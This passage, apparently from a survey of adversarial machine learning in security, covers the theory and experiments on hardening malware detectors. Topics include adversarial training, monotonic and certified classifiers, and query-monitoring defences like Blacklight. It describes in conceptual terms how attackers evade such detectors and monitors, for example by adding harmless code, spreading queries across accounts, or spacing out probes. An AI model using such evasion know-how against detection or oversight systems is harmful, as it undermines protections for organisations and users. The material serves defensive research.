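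The reason is easier to see with malicious and harmless files as the two classes. After the attack, most malicious files have the strong feature of malware and the weak features of harmless software. So do the 5% of harmless files whose strong feature is misleading. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% can flag at most a fifth of those harmless files (1% out of 5%), so it can flag at most a fifth of the altered malware that looks the same. That malware makes up 95% of all altered malware, which gives the limit of 19%. Similarly, a false positive rate of 0.1% would limit detection of altered malware to 1.9%.

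The supplier's message in the three-feature mail filter caused the same problem, because it looked identical to the disguised fraud. The size of the problem depends on how often the strong feature appears in harmless files. If it appeared in only 0.01% of them instead of 5%, a detector could flag every file that had it and catch 95% of the altered malware with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Under the theorem, robustness therefore greatly reduces accuracy only where the evidence that an attacker cannot change is also common in harmless files. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives a more general upper limit on the error that attacks can cause, and proves that the limit is essentially exact for some data. Like the result of Tsipras and colleagues, that proof concerns data that can exist, and the trade-off may be milder for real data.

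Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked four standard image collections. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, images from different classes were at least three times as far apart as the largest change that attackers usually make in experiments. They then proved that if classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and no change of size *r* or less can fool it. This is because an input that moves by at most *r* is still within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from every other. They concluded that the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from current training methods and is not inevitable.

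This result is encouraging for images, although building the classifier in the proof requires knowing where each class lies. Security data may not have the same separation. The distance would have to reflect what an attacker can do to a working file or message, and in the mail example the distance between the altered fraudulent message and the supplier's message is zero.

### Small changes in many dimensions

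A more pessimistic group of results suggests that small changes are enough to fool any classifier if the inputs have many features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start with points on a sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies very close to any boundary that cuts it in half. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere. A random point from that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of the wrong verdict, with a probability of at least

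1 − *V* √(π/8) exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2),

where *n* is the number of dimensions and *V* measures how tightly the class is packed. *V* is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere, and 2 if it is spread evenly over half of it.

Suppose that *V* is 2 and ε is 0.1, about 3% of the distance between opposite points. The formula guarantees a probability of only 24% with 101 dimensions, but 99.2% with 1,001. The shape of the boundary makes no difference, so no training method could help.

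However, the result depends heavily on *V*. If the class occupies less than about 0.4% of the sphere, the formula for 1,001 dimensions guarantees nothing. Real programs and messages probably fill a tiny part of the space of possible feature values, since few random combinations describe anything that anyone would write. Similar theorems for balls and cubes, summarised in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), also measure the size of each region as if points were spread evenly. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

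*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how strongly this geometric effect applies to real data sets and found that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a study of deep-learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, and probably not a full explanation of practical attacks.

Security models also differ from the sphere in what counts as a successful change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes theorems that compare the model's prediction for the altered input with the original input's label from those that compare it with the altered input's true class. An evasion attack has to meet the second criterion, so a small change that breaks the program is useless to a malware author. Very large changes can be useful, since the file's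 bytes don't have to look convincing to anyone. Limiting the size of changes therefore describes the attacker poorly, because it allows changes that are useless and can exclude ones that work.

### Results that favour the defender

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) is about how much training data a defender needs. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a type of classifier by its VC-dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. A more flexible type generally needs more data. For linear classifiers with *d* features, the VC-dimension is *d* + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that it stays the same when an attacker can move each input within a fixed limit, so the usual guarantee about how much data is enough still applies.

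If the attacker can change *k* of the features without limit, the VC-dimension falls to *d* + 1 − *k*, since those features become useless and there is less to learn. The defender is no better off, because the guarantee covers only how close training comes to the best available classifier. Cullina and colleagues also proved that a stronger attacker can never improve that classifier's performance and may reduce it. With nonlinear classifiers, an attacker can make the VC-dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

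The theorem for linear classifiers assumes that the attacker can raise and lower features equally easily, but adding words to a message is often easier than removing them. It also assumes that future inputs, before the attacker alters them, come from the same source as the training data, and concept drift gradually breaks that condition. Even with enough data, finding the best classifier can take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) presents this as a separate explanation for why models remain vulnerable. It also cites an earlier result in which robust learning needed up to about √*d* times as many examples as ordinary learning, where *d* is the number of features. For the 2,568 features of EMBER2024, that would be roughly 50 times as many.

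A more recent paper, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025), fits malware much better. It replaces the assumption of small changes with a list of the kinds of change an attacker can make. Adding material to a finished program is easy, while removing parts without the source code is often hard. The paper therefore uses features that the listed changes can only increase, such as the number of sections in a file, and a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises. No sequence of listed changes, however long, can then turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one. This is a form of certified robustness, a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

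Many ordinary features do not qualify. For example, a byte's share of the file falls when the attacker adds other bytes, even though its count stays the same. The three-feature mail filter would meet the condition if its owner removed the credit for business words, but it would then block the supplier's message. The guarantee can therefore increase false positives, and experiments on hardened models have measured such increases.

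Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse: any detector that resists the listed changes can be rewritten as one whose score only rises, after suitable processing of its features. Searching only among such detectors therefore excludes no robust solution in principle, but an accurate one may not exist. The guarantee covers only the listed changes, and an attacker who has the source code can remove things that the proof treats as fixed.

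### False alarms and repeated attempts

None of these theorems settles the common claim that the attacker has the advantage because the defender must stop every attempt while the attacker needs only one success. The simple arithmetic below, which uses illustrative figures rather than measurements, helps to test that claim.

Suppose an organisation's detector scans 10 million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones a day. Raising its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases false alarms from 10,000 to 100,000 a day. If the detector performs like the 2018 EMBER model, this also raises its detection rate by about 5.2 percentage points, so it catches about 52 more malicious files a day. That is about 1,700 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Few organisations could investigate 90,000 more alarms a day, so the defender cannot simply lower the detection threshold until nothing gets through.

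An attacker can try repeatedly. If each variant of a malicious file evades detection independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* variants gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, 300 variants give the attacker about a 95% chance. With *p* at 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 for the same chance. A program can easily produce that many, so a detector that stops 99.9% of variants may delay a determined attacker only briefly.

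But this calculation treats failed attempts as free. Suppose that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *q*, and that noticing one ends the attack. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, ends the attack with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, or leaves the attacker free to try again. The attacker's overall chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

| Chance that the defender notices a failed attempt | Attacker's overall success if 1% of variants escape | Attacker's overall success if 0.1% of variants escape |
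|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

Two modest defences can therefore be very effective together. If an attacker starts with a 50% chance of success, either a tenfold cut in the escape rate or a tenfold improvement in noticing failures reduces that chance to about 9%. Each improvement divides the attacker's odds by roughly ten, so both together reduce the chance to about 1%.

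Monitoring also limits how many queries an attacker can make without being noticed. Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignored the attacker's need for secrecy, although they noted that their search made the attacker's intentions easier to infer. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each query, an attack of 1,000 queries stays hidden 37% of the time. An attack of 9,000 queries, the lowest median in Lowd and Meek's experiment, stays hidden about once in 8,000 attempts. A number of queries that is small in theory may therefore be far too large when the defender is watching, though experiments are needed to show how well defenders detect probing.

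The miss rates of successive detection layers can multiply in a similar way. If a model misses 10% of altered files and a separate check on program behaviour misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. A third such layer would reduce this to 0.1%. False positive rates at most add up, so if each of the three layers wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, together they flag no more than 0.3%, or 30,000 files a day in the example.

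Attackers have costs too, as in the game studied by Dalvi and colleagues. Suppose each variant costs $1 to make and test, and a successful one earns $500. If 1% of variants escape detection, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average and makes a $400 profit. If only 0.1% escape, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average and loses $500. A detector with the lower escape rate would still miss some files if attackers kept trying, but a rational attacker would look for an easier target.

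### Where the arithmetic breaks down

These calculations assume that attempts and layers are independent, which they often are not. Variants of one program resemble each other, so they may all escape or all be caught. An average escape rate of 1% could mean that all variants of one program in 100 escape and none of the others do. An attacker who makes 300 variants of a randomly chosen program would then succeed 1% of the time, instead of the 95% expected if attempts were independent. This helps the defender against an attacker who makes variants blindly. An attacker who learns from each result can do better than the formula suggests, because the escape rate rises as the search goes on.

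Similar layers help the attacker, because two models trained on similar files probably rely on similar weak features. Tsipras and colleagues show that, in their artificial problem, an alteration that reverses those features works on separately trained classifiers. In the worst case, the second layer misses everything the first one misses, and the combined miss rate remains at 10%. A layer that uses different evidence is therefore worth more than another model of the same kind.

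Detecting an attempt may not end the attack. If a blocked attacker can start again from a new account, and each campaign has a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent campaigns succeeds is about 61%. Detecting probes helps the defender much more if new accounts are expensive or the defender can link them together.

An attacker can also reuse an altered file that escapes detection. If it gets past a product at 1,000 customers, the $1,000 search in the earlier example costs only $1 per customer, and the unprofitable attack becomes very profitable. But a vendor that identifies the file at one customer can block it at all the others, so the attacker's profit depends on how many customers the file reaches before the vendor blocks it.

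Offline testing is the strongest argument against relying on monitoring. An attacker who buys a copy of the product and disconnects it from the network can test thousands of variants with no chance of detection, so *q* is zero until the attacker sends the finished file to a victim. If the escape rate stays above zero, an attacker who tests enough variants will almost certainly evade the copy. Success against the victim is less certain, because the victim may have defences that the copy lacks, such as checks that run only on the vendor's servers or a record of whom the organisation has dealt with before.

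## Experiments on hardening the model itself

If an attacker can test altered files in private, the defender needs a model that few alterations can fool. Researchers have tried to build one by training it on files altered to evade detection, by making it ignore evidence that a file is harmless, and by classifying many pieces of a file separately and combining the results by vote. Each method has sharply reduced evasion in at least one experiment, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the attack tested.

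### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Much of what researchers know about testing defences comes from image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by changing the input at random. Standard attacks then stalled, as the search against neural networks had in the PDF experiment of 2013. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness, which broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

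Reviewers then began to expect adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they studied, although the developers of most of them had tried to test adaptively. They concluded that no standard set of attacks is enough to test every defence, because each defence needs an attack designed for it and aimed at the whole system. In 2025, filters meant to protect language models also failed under adaptive testing.

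Because of these evaluations, a developer who reports that an attack failed now has to show that the attack was strong. If a detector was trained on files altered by an attack, testing it with the same attack shows whether that attack can still succeed, but not how the detector would handle a different one.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. In the usual notation, the defender looks for the model parameters *θ* that solve

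min over *θ* of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; *θ*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a file, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is high when the model is wrong, and Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker is allowed to make. For each file, the inner part of the formula selects the version in that set with the highest loss. E is the average of these losses over all files, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters to minimise that average.

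In practice, the defender trains a model, attacks it, adds the altered files that evaded detection to the training data with the label "malicious", and trains again. The defender stops when the attack finds few new evasive files or when time runs out.

The three-feature mail filter illustrates the effect. It flags any message that scores 4 or more. The fraudulent message starts at 5, and each business word the sender adds subtracts half a point. If training covers messages with up to ten added words, that deduction must fall to 0.1 points per word, so that the fraud still scores 5 − (10 × 0.1) = 4. An eleventh word lowers the score to 3.9, and the message gets through again. The genuine supplier's message, with three business words, now scores 4.7, so the filter quarantines it. The choice of Δ therefore determines both which attacks the filter resists and how much legitimate mail it blocks.

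For images, Δ is easy to define because each pixel may change by a small amount, and the gradient shows in which direction. For programs, Δ would have to contain every change an attacker can make to a file without breaking it, and nobody can list all of those. Defenders instead use a set of known changes. Most of these, such as adding a section to a file, can't be made in small steps, so they can't be searched by following a gradient. If the set is too small, training leaves out attacks the model will face. If it includes changes that would break the program, the model may lose accuracy by being trained to resist files that could never run.

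The search is also slow, because every candidate has to be a working file. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) took about 15 minutes to update an ordinary detector for a new month. When they also attacked the older malware in the training data, that step alone took nearly 18 hours per update, even with 30 attacks running in parallel.

### Image-style training on Windows malware

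Li and colleagues tested whether the quick method from image research also protects malware detectors, which would save a great deal of work. They used a detector built to cope with concept drift. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network first trained on photographs. Each month, the detector learns from 500 newly labelled files and a fixed stock of older ones, and they then tested it on the following month's malware. They did this for five months of 2024, with thresholds set for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

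The experiments used two attacks. The image-style attack has full access to the model and changes every pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in the weak version and 8 in the strong one. The altered image may not correspond to a program that runs. The other attack, MalGuise, rewrites the program file while preserving what it does. It has access only to the detector's score and may enlarge the file by at most 5%. The table gives average evasion rates for the detector without hardening and for four of the eight hardened versions.

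| Attacked files used in training | Weak image-style attack | Strong image-style attack | File-rewriting attack | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weak image-style | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strong image-style | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Rewritten files, new malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Rewritten files, old and new malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

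Image-style training worked well against the image-style attack, provided the training attack was as strong as the test attack. It made no consistent difference against rewritten files, which evaded the six detectors trained this way at rates of 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% for the detector without hardening. Training on rewritten files gave no protection against the image-style attack.

The second failure matters less than the first, since a criminal needs a program that runs. Training on rewritten versions of the new malware cut evasion from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of ordinary detection, though training took about three times the resources. Adding rewritten versions of the older malware lowered evasion by another two percentage points, but it cut the detection of unaltered malware by more than half.

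Even the useful result is uncertain. To compare detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions had caught. At the strictest setting, this left just 54 files in one month. The evasion rate without hardening also had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across months.

It is also surprising that the rewriting attack did so poorly against a detector with no hardening, because in a check by Li and colleagues it evaded MalConv, the neural network mentioned earlier, more than 90% of the time. They suggest that the image network smooths out small local changes, which leaves the attack with little signal to guide its search. A weak signal also made the broken image defences look strong, so an attack designed for this detector might do much better. Each hardened detector failed when Li and colleagues tested it against an attack it had not trained on, but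 they did not try a second attack that produces working files.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from repeating the cycle. It treats hardening as a bilevel problem, in which the attacker's best response is nested inside the defender's choice of model, as in the min-max formula. The attacker is a program that learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows file get it past the detector. After each round, the defender retrains the detector on the original files and every successful altered file so far.

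They trained a separate detector for each of three malware families, using a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) and the EMBER features. The table shows the evasion rates.

| Malware family | No hardening | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

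The paper's main result, a fall from as much as 90% to between 0 and 1.89%, therefore compares repeated rounds with a single round. The DCRat results are the strongest evidence for continuing to retrain. The attacker produced 155 new evasive files in each of three consecutive rounds, and then none. A defender who stopped after the second round would have concluded that retraining was useless.

The experiment was very small, however, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless files per family for training, tuning and testing combined. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files, so 1.89% would be one file out of 53. Even if none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Jurečková and colleagues also report that hardening raised the average number of queries per successful evasion of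 the Strab detector from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure appears to come from a single file.

Jurečková and colleagues give no false positive rate. Each hardened detector wrongly flagged at most about one harmless test file, but about 50 harmless files are too few to show whether the rate is below 0.1%. Telling one malware family from harmless software is also much easier than what a commercial detector has to do. In the final test, the attacker searched again for ways past the finished detector, but used the same tool and the same kinds of change as in training. This shows only that this attacker ran out of ways to evade the detector, which is much weaker than the "near-total immunity" the researchers claim.

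### What happens when the attacker gets new tools

A larger study on Android malware tests a different attack and a different set of changes, both of which were missing from the Windows experiments. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent to disguise malicious apps by adding fragments of code from harmless ones. The agent learns from rewards which fragment to add next and when to submit the app to the detector. Against detectors that returned only a verdict, it got an average of 78.8% of the malware through within 20 queries, across 1,764 combinations of the detector it practised on and the one it attacked.

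McFadden and colleagues then hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds, using a version of the agent with full access to the model. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which at each step adds the fragment that lowers the score most. They tested every detector against both attacks, on malware from the two years after the detector's training period.

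On average, the detectors trained on REPLICANT missed 9.9% of the malware altered by REPLICANT and 16.3% of the malware altered by the other, step-by-step attack, which they had not trained on. The detectors trained on the step-by-step attack missed 35.6% of its files and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. The step-by-step attack keeps reusing the same few fragments, while an agent that is still learning tries many combinations, which exposes the detector to more of what an attacker could do. However, one of the seven detectors trained on REPLICANT still missed 51.2% of the files altered by the step-by-step attack.

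But both attacks drew on the same collection of code fragments. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against only half the fragments, then gave the attacker the rest in steps. REPLICANT's evasion rate rose from 8.7% with the original half to 91.3% with the full set. Most of the protection evidently depended on which fragments the detectors had seen, and real attackers can collect new fragments from any harmless app.

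Hardening also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files at first. McFadden and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses malware or flags harmless apps. In the first month after training, the hardened detectors averaged 74.8, compared with 80.4 for the originals. Over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better, averaging 29.5 against 26.7, although scores that low suggest that concept drift did far more damage than hardening. The F1 score does not show how many more harmless apps the hardened detectors flagged, so some of the gain in robustness may come from detectors that raise more alarms.

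A detector also needs regular updates, which can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues tested this with attackers that had trained on the original detectors and did not adapt afterwards. An attacker with full access during its training got 0.1% of its files past the hardened detectors, but 19.4% after monthly updates on 400 newly labelled apps. Adding one round of attack and retraining to every monthly update reduced this to 0.6%, with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary apps. An attacker that kept learning would presumably do better. Still, the experiment suggests that an organisation needs to keep hardening a detector as part of its regular maintenance.

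### Monotonic classifiers

Adversarial training prepares a model for the features an attacker is expected to add. If the classifier is monotonic, meaning its score never falls when a feature is added, the attacker gains nothing by adding features. Gimenez and colleagues distinguish this from the stricter alternative of using only features that the attacker can hardly change, in which case any type of classifier is safe.

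Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) compared monotonic and ordinary detectors in *More Is Never Less*, using nearly 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained every detector on the first year's apps and updated it each month with 400 labelled apps. Five attacks could each add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to a malicious app, with methods ranging from picking fragments at random to choosing them using full knowledge of the model. The full-knowledge attack evaded the ordinary detectors 96.4% of the time on average, while none of the five attacks evaded a monotonic detector.

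The zero follows from the mathematics, but the experiment also showed how easily a builder can get the mathematics wrong. When Herzog and colleagues applied the constraint only to the last layer of a neural network, the attack with full knowledge still succeeded every time, because additions could lower the values that earlier layers passed on. A similar mistake can occur in networks with separate outputs for "malicious" and "harmless". Even if no weight is negative, an added feature can raise the "harmless" output more than the "malicious" one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supposedly protected model in a public evasion contest had a fault of this kind.

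Making a detector monotonic reduces its accuracy. A monotonic detector cannot treat harmless features as evidence that an app is safe, so it has to identify malware by suspicious features alone. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. With the usual list of 10,000 features, Herzog and colleagues put the share of malware in this position at 32%. Monotonic versions of three existing detectors lost 22.8%, 37.2% and 64.9% of their F1 scores on unaltered apps.

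Earlier monotonic detectors also lost some of their ability to detect malware. Herzog and colleagues cite one by Incer and colleagues (2018) whose detection rate fell by about 13%. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an earlier monotonic malware classifier caught only 62% of later malware in a collection of more than 1.1 million programs.

With MalSets, a new design by Herzog and colleagues, the share of malware that the detector cannot separate from harmless apps falls from 32% to 3%, because the detector uses every feature rather than just 10,000. A language model turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, so the detector can also use features that did not exist when it was trained. A small network then converts these lists into a common set of signals, and the detector keeps the highest value of each signal across all the app's features. Adding a feature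 can raise that maximum but never lower it, and the last step combines the maxima using only positive weights.

MalSets reached an F1 score of 38.4, slightly above the 37.5 of a widely used neural network without protection. The same design without the robustness constraint reached 48.1, so the constraint lowered the score by a fifth.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many attackers alter their files. When Herzog and colleagues attacked all the malware and used some of the attacked apps for the monthly updates, the unconstrained version's score fell to 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how far the attacker went, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. If the score fell in proportion to the share of malware that attackers alter, which is only a rough assumption, MalSets would score higher once that share reached a point between 55% and 85%. An organisation that sees few altered files would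 do better with the unconstrained version.

These comparisons use F1 scores rather than detection at a fixed false positive rate, so they don't show how MalSets would perform at the strict thresholds most owners need. The guarantee also covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive attack that uses additions, but not against attacks that remove or disguise suspicious features, although they call such attacks feasible.

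### Certified robustness by majority vote

A monotonic classifier has certified robustness against additions of any size. Gibert and colleagues obtained a guarantee that covers any kind of change, as long as the change affects only a small part of the file.

One method splits a Windows program into chunks of equal length, for example 512 bytes. A neural network, trained on single chunks taken at random from files, classifies each chunk separately as malicious or benign. The program gets the classification that most of its chunks receive, and a tie counts as malicious. An attacker who changes one chunk can change only that chunk's classification.

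Suppose that 70 of a file's 100 chunks vote malicious and 30 vote harmless. If the attacker rewrites 19 of the malicious chunks and all of them switch to harmless, the vote is still 51 to 49 for malicious. Switching 20 produces a tie, which leaves the file flagged, so the attacker must switch at least 21 to evade detection. This limit holds however clever the attack is and whether or not the attacker knows the model, because the proof assumes that every chunk the attacker rewrites votes the wrong way.

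To express the limit in bytes, Gibert and colleagues allow for an edit that starts in the middle of a chunk. A continuous edit of *p* bytes touches at most

*k* = ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1

chunks of *z* bytes, where the brackets mean rounding up. The verdict is safe if the malicious votes exceed the harmless ones by at least 2*k*, since each changed vote takes one from one side and gives it to the other. In the example, the margin of 40 votes covers 20 chunks, so the attacker can overwrite any continuous stretch of up to 9,728 bytes in this file of 51,200 bytes without changing the verdict.

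Inserting new material is less effective for the attacker, because the original 70 votes remain and the attacker would need to add 41 harmless votes to outnumber them. The original votes remain only if the insertion doesn't shift the rest of the file across the chunk boundaries, so the method first pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks.

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on Windows programs of up to 1 megabyte, collected in 2019 and 2020. One version, which used MalConv with 512-byte chunks, classified 96.1% of unaltered test files correctly, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. The table shows the share of files for which the verdict was both correct and guaranteed.

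| Size of the edit relative to the file | Overwriting existing bytes | Inserting new bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In actual attacks on 500 malicious files, combining several kinds of insertion cut ordinary MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 33.0%, and the voting version's from 96.8% to 85.2%. The proof guaranteed the voting version a rate of at least 81.6%, a kind of guarantee that no experiment with adversarial training can provide. The guaranteed figure is more useful than the measured one because a better search could push the measured rate down towards 81.6% but not below it, as long as the edits stay within the same limits.

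The false positive rate is less reassuring. Gibert and colleagues report overall accuracy, and if the error rate of about 4% is the same for malicious and harmless files, the detector wrongly flags about 4% of harmless files. An owner who needs a rate below 0.1% would have to require more than a simple majority of votes before the detector raises an alarm, which weakens the guarantee. If the detector flagged a file only when at least 60 of 100 chunks voted malicious, the file in the example would be safe against changes to 10 chunks instead of 20.

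Other certified detectors set the limit in different units. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes guarantees against attacks that insert a given number of branches into a PDF's internal structure. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists several more detectors that, like the chunk method, classify many partial or altered copies of a file. Gibert and colleagues cite one that randomly deletes bytes and certifies 91% of files, but only against edits of up to 128 bytes, while common attacks change thousands.

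An attacker can get around the chunk guarantee in several ways. Many small edits spread across the file are more effective than one large one, because changing a single byte is enough to compromise a whole chunk. In the example, changing 21 bytes in the right places could in principle be enough, if the program still ran. Compressing or encrypting the program, as malware authors have long done, changes nearly every chunk at once. The simplest way is to add as much harmless material as the file already contains. Gibert and colleagues tried this and found that detection dropped significantly. Doubling the size of a program smaller than a megabyte takes an attacker almost no effort. A monotonic classifier would resist this attack. Neither method covers a program that its author has rewritten from the source code, so catching that would take evidence from outside the model, such as what the program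 does when it runs.

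## Experiments on defences around the model

A defender can also watch how the attacker behaves, because finding an evasive file usually takes many failed attempts. The defender can record those attempts, block whoever makes them, pass doubtful files to a second detector, and retrain the model when an evasive file gets through.

### The case for judging the whole system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers ask too much of defences and too little of attacks. Researchers expect a new defence to protect an isolated model against an attacker who knows how it works and can query it without limit, and also against attacks nobody has designed yet. Real models run inside systems that can log and limit queries, raise alarms and respond, but researchers give these measures little credit because they assume a well-informed attacker will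 get around them. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing models, either changed the model or filtered its inputs. They also counted the 2023 papers on evasion at two leading security conferences and found 21 about attacks and four about defences.

Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on a hospital model that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides one improper request among others chosen to make it look normal. Even when the attack required only partial knowledge of the access log, the attacker needed to know about 30% of a week's entries, or roughly 24,700. They estimate that a doctor working seven days a week would see about 140 entries. Anyone able to learn the rest would probably work in the IT department and could bypass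 the model.

There are good reasons for the strict standard, however. Attackers choose their methods after the defender has chosen a defence, and the image defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke had looked strong in their developers' own tests. One skilled person can also write a tool that many unskilled people use, so the typical criminal's lack of expertise offers limited protection. Eykholt and colleagues themselves accept that only a robust model helps once the attacker has an evasive input. But they argue that producing that input usually takes many queries, which a defender might notice. They compare this to a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords.

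### How a stateful defence works

Most black-box attacks work by making small changes to an input and comparing the model's responses. Their queries are therefore much more similar to each other than those of ordinary users. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for this pattern, so it does not need to determine whether any single input is malicious.

Blacklight, a stateful defence for image classifiers, reduces each image to a short fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then computes a hash (a short code) for each of many overlapping strips of pixels. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the fingerprint and compares them with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries. If about half of them match, Blacklight rejects the new query as a near-duplicate. Other stateful defences use a neural network to compute the fingerprint, or ban the account instead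 of rejecting the query.

The defender also has to decide whose queries to compare. If the defence keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can spread the search over several accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested a defence of this kind that banned accounts. Six standard attacks got around it using between 2 and 21 accounts on average. Blacklight avoids this weakness by comparing each query with those of all users, but this increases the risk that similar inputs from two innocent users will be mistaken for an attack.

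### An experiment with monitoring

Eykholt and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector on a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They ran 100 trials per setting. In each trial, the attacker had to get a different photograph misclassified before Blacklight raised an alarm. Blacklight stored only the last 50 queries.

Without a detector, every attack succeeded, even against a model hardened by adversarial training. Against the hardened model, the white-box attack needed an average of 21 queries and the black-box attack needed 72. When the Blacklight detector was added to the hardened model, it caught 93 of the white-box attackers and 87 of the black-box attackers, usually within the first few rounds of the search. Without the hardening, Blacklight caught only 59 white-box and 76 black-box attackers, because more of them succeeded before they had made enough similar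 queries to be detected.

In the white-box experiment, every step of the search went through the monitored model, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model could run the whole search on a private copy. The 93 catches therefore show how conspicuous the search is, but they are weak evidence of protection against someone who has the model.

Eykholt and colleagues then let the attackers submit unrelated, harmless images between rounds of probing to push the earlier probes out of the detector's memory.

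| Harmless rounds between probing rounds | White-box attackers caught | Black-box attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 87 |
| 7 | 86 | 84 |
| 15 | 80 | 81 |
| 35 | 75 | 67 |

In the last row, the results for the black-box attack add up to only 90 trials. According to Eykholt and colleagues, attackers succeeded almost every time when they left more than 35 harmless rounds between probes. They give no figures for these longer gaps, but a sharp change is plausible, because a detector that stores 50 queries cannot match a probe with one it no longer holds.

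The black-box attack took about 15 rounds without a detector, so spacing out the probes with 50 harmless queries between rounds would add about 700 queries. The attacker also has to guess how much query history the detector stores, and a guess that is too low raises an alarm. A defender can make the attack much slower by storing more history. Blacklight's designers proposed a store that covers all users and is emptied once a day. Feng and colleagues cite the designers' estimate that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

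Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a shared history would cause false alarms by running Blacklight on three sets of ordinary inputs: 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 spoken commands. It found no near-duplicates in any of the sets. But when Feng and colleagues ran it on about a million small images, it wrongly matched 0.2% of them. At that rate, an organisation that scans 10 million harmless files a day would get 20,000 false matches daily.

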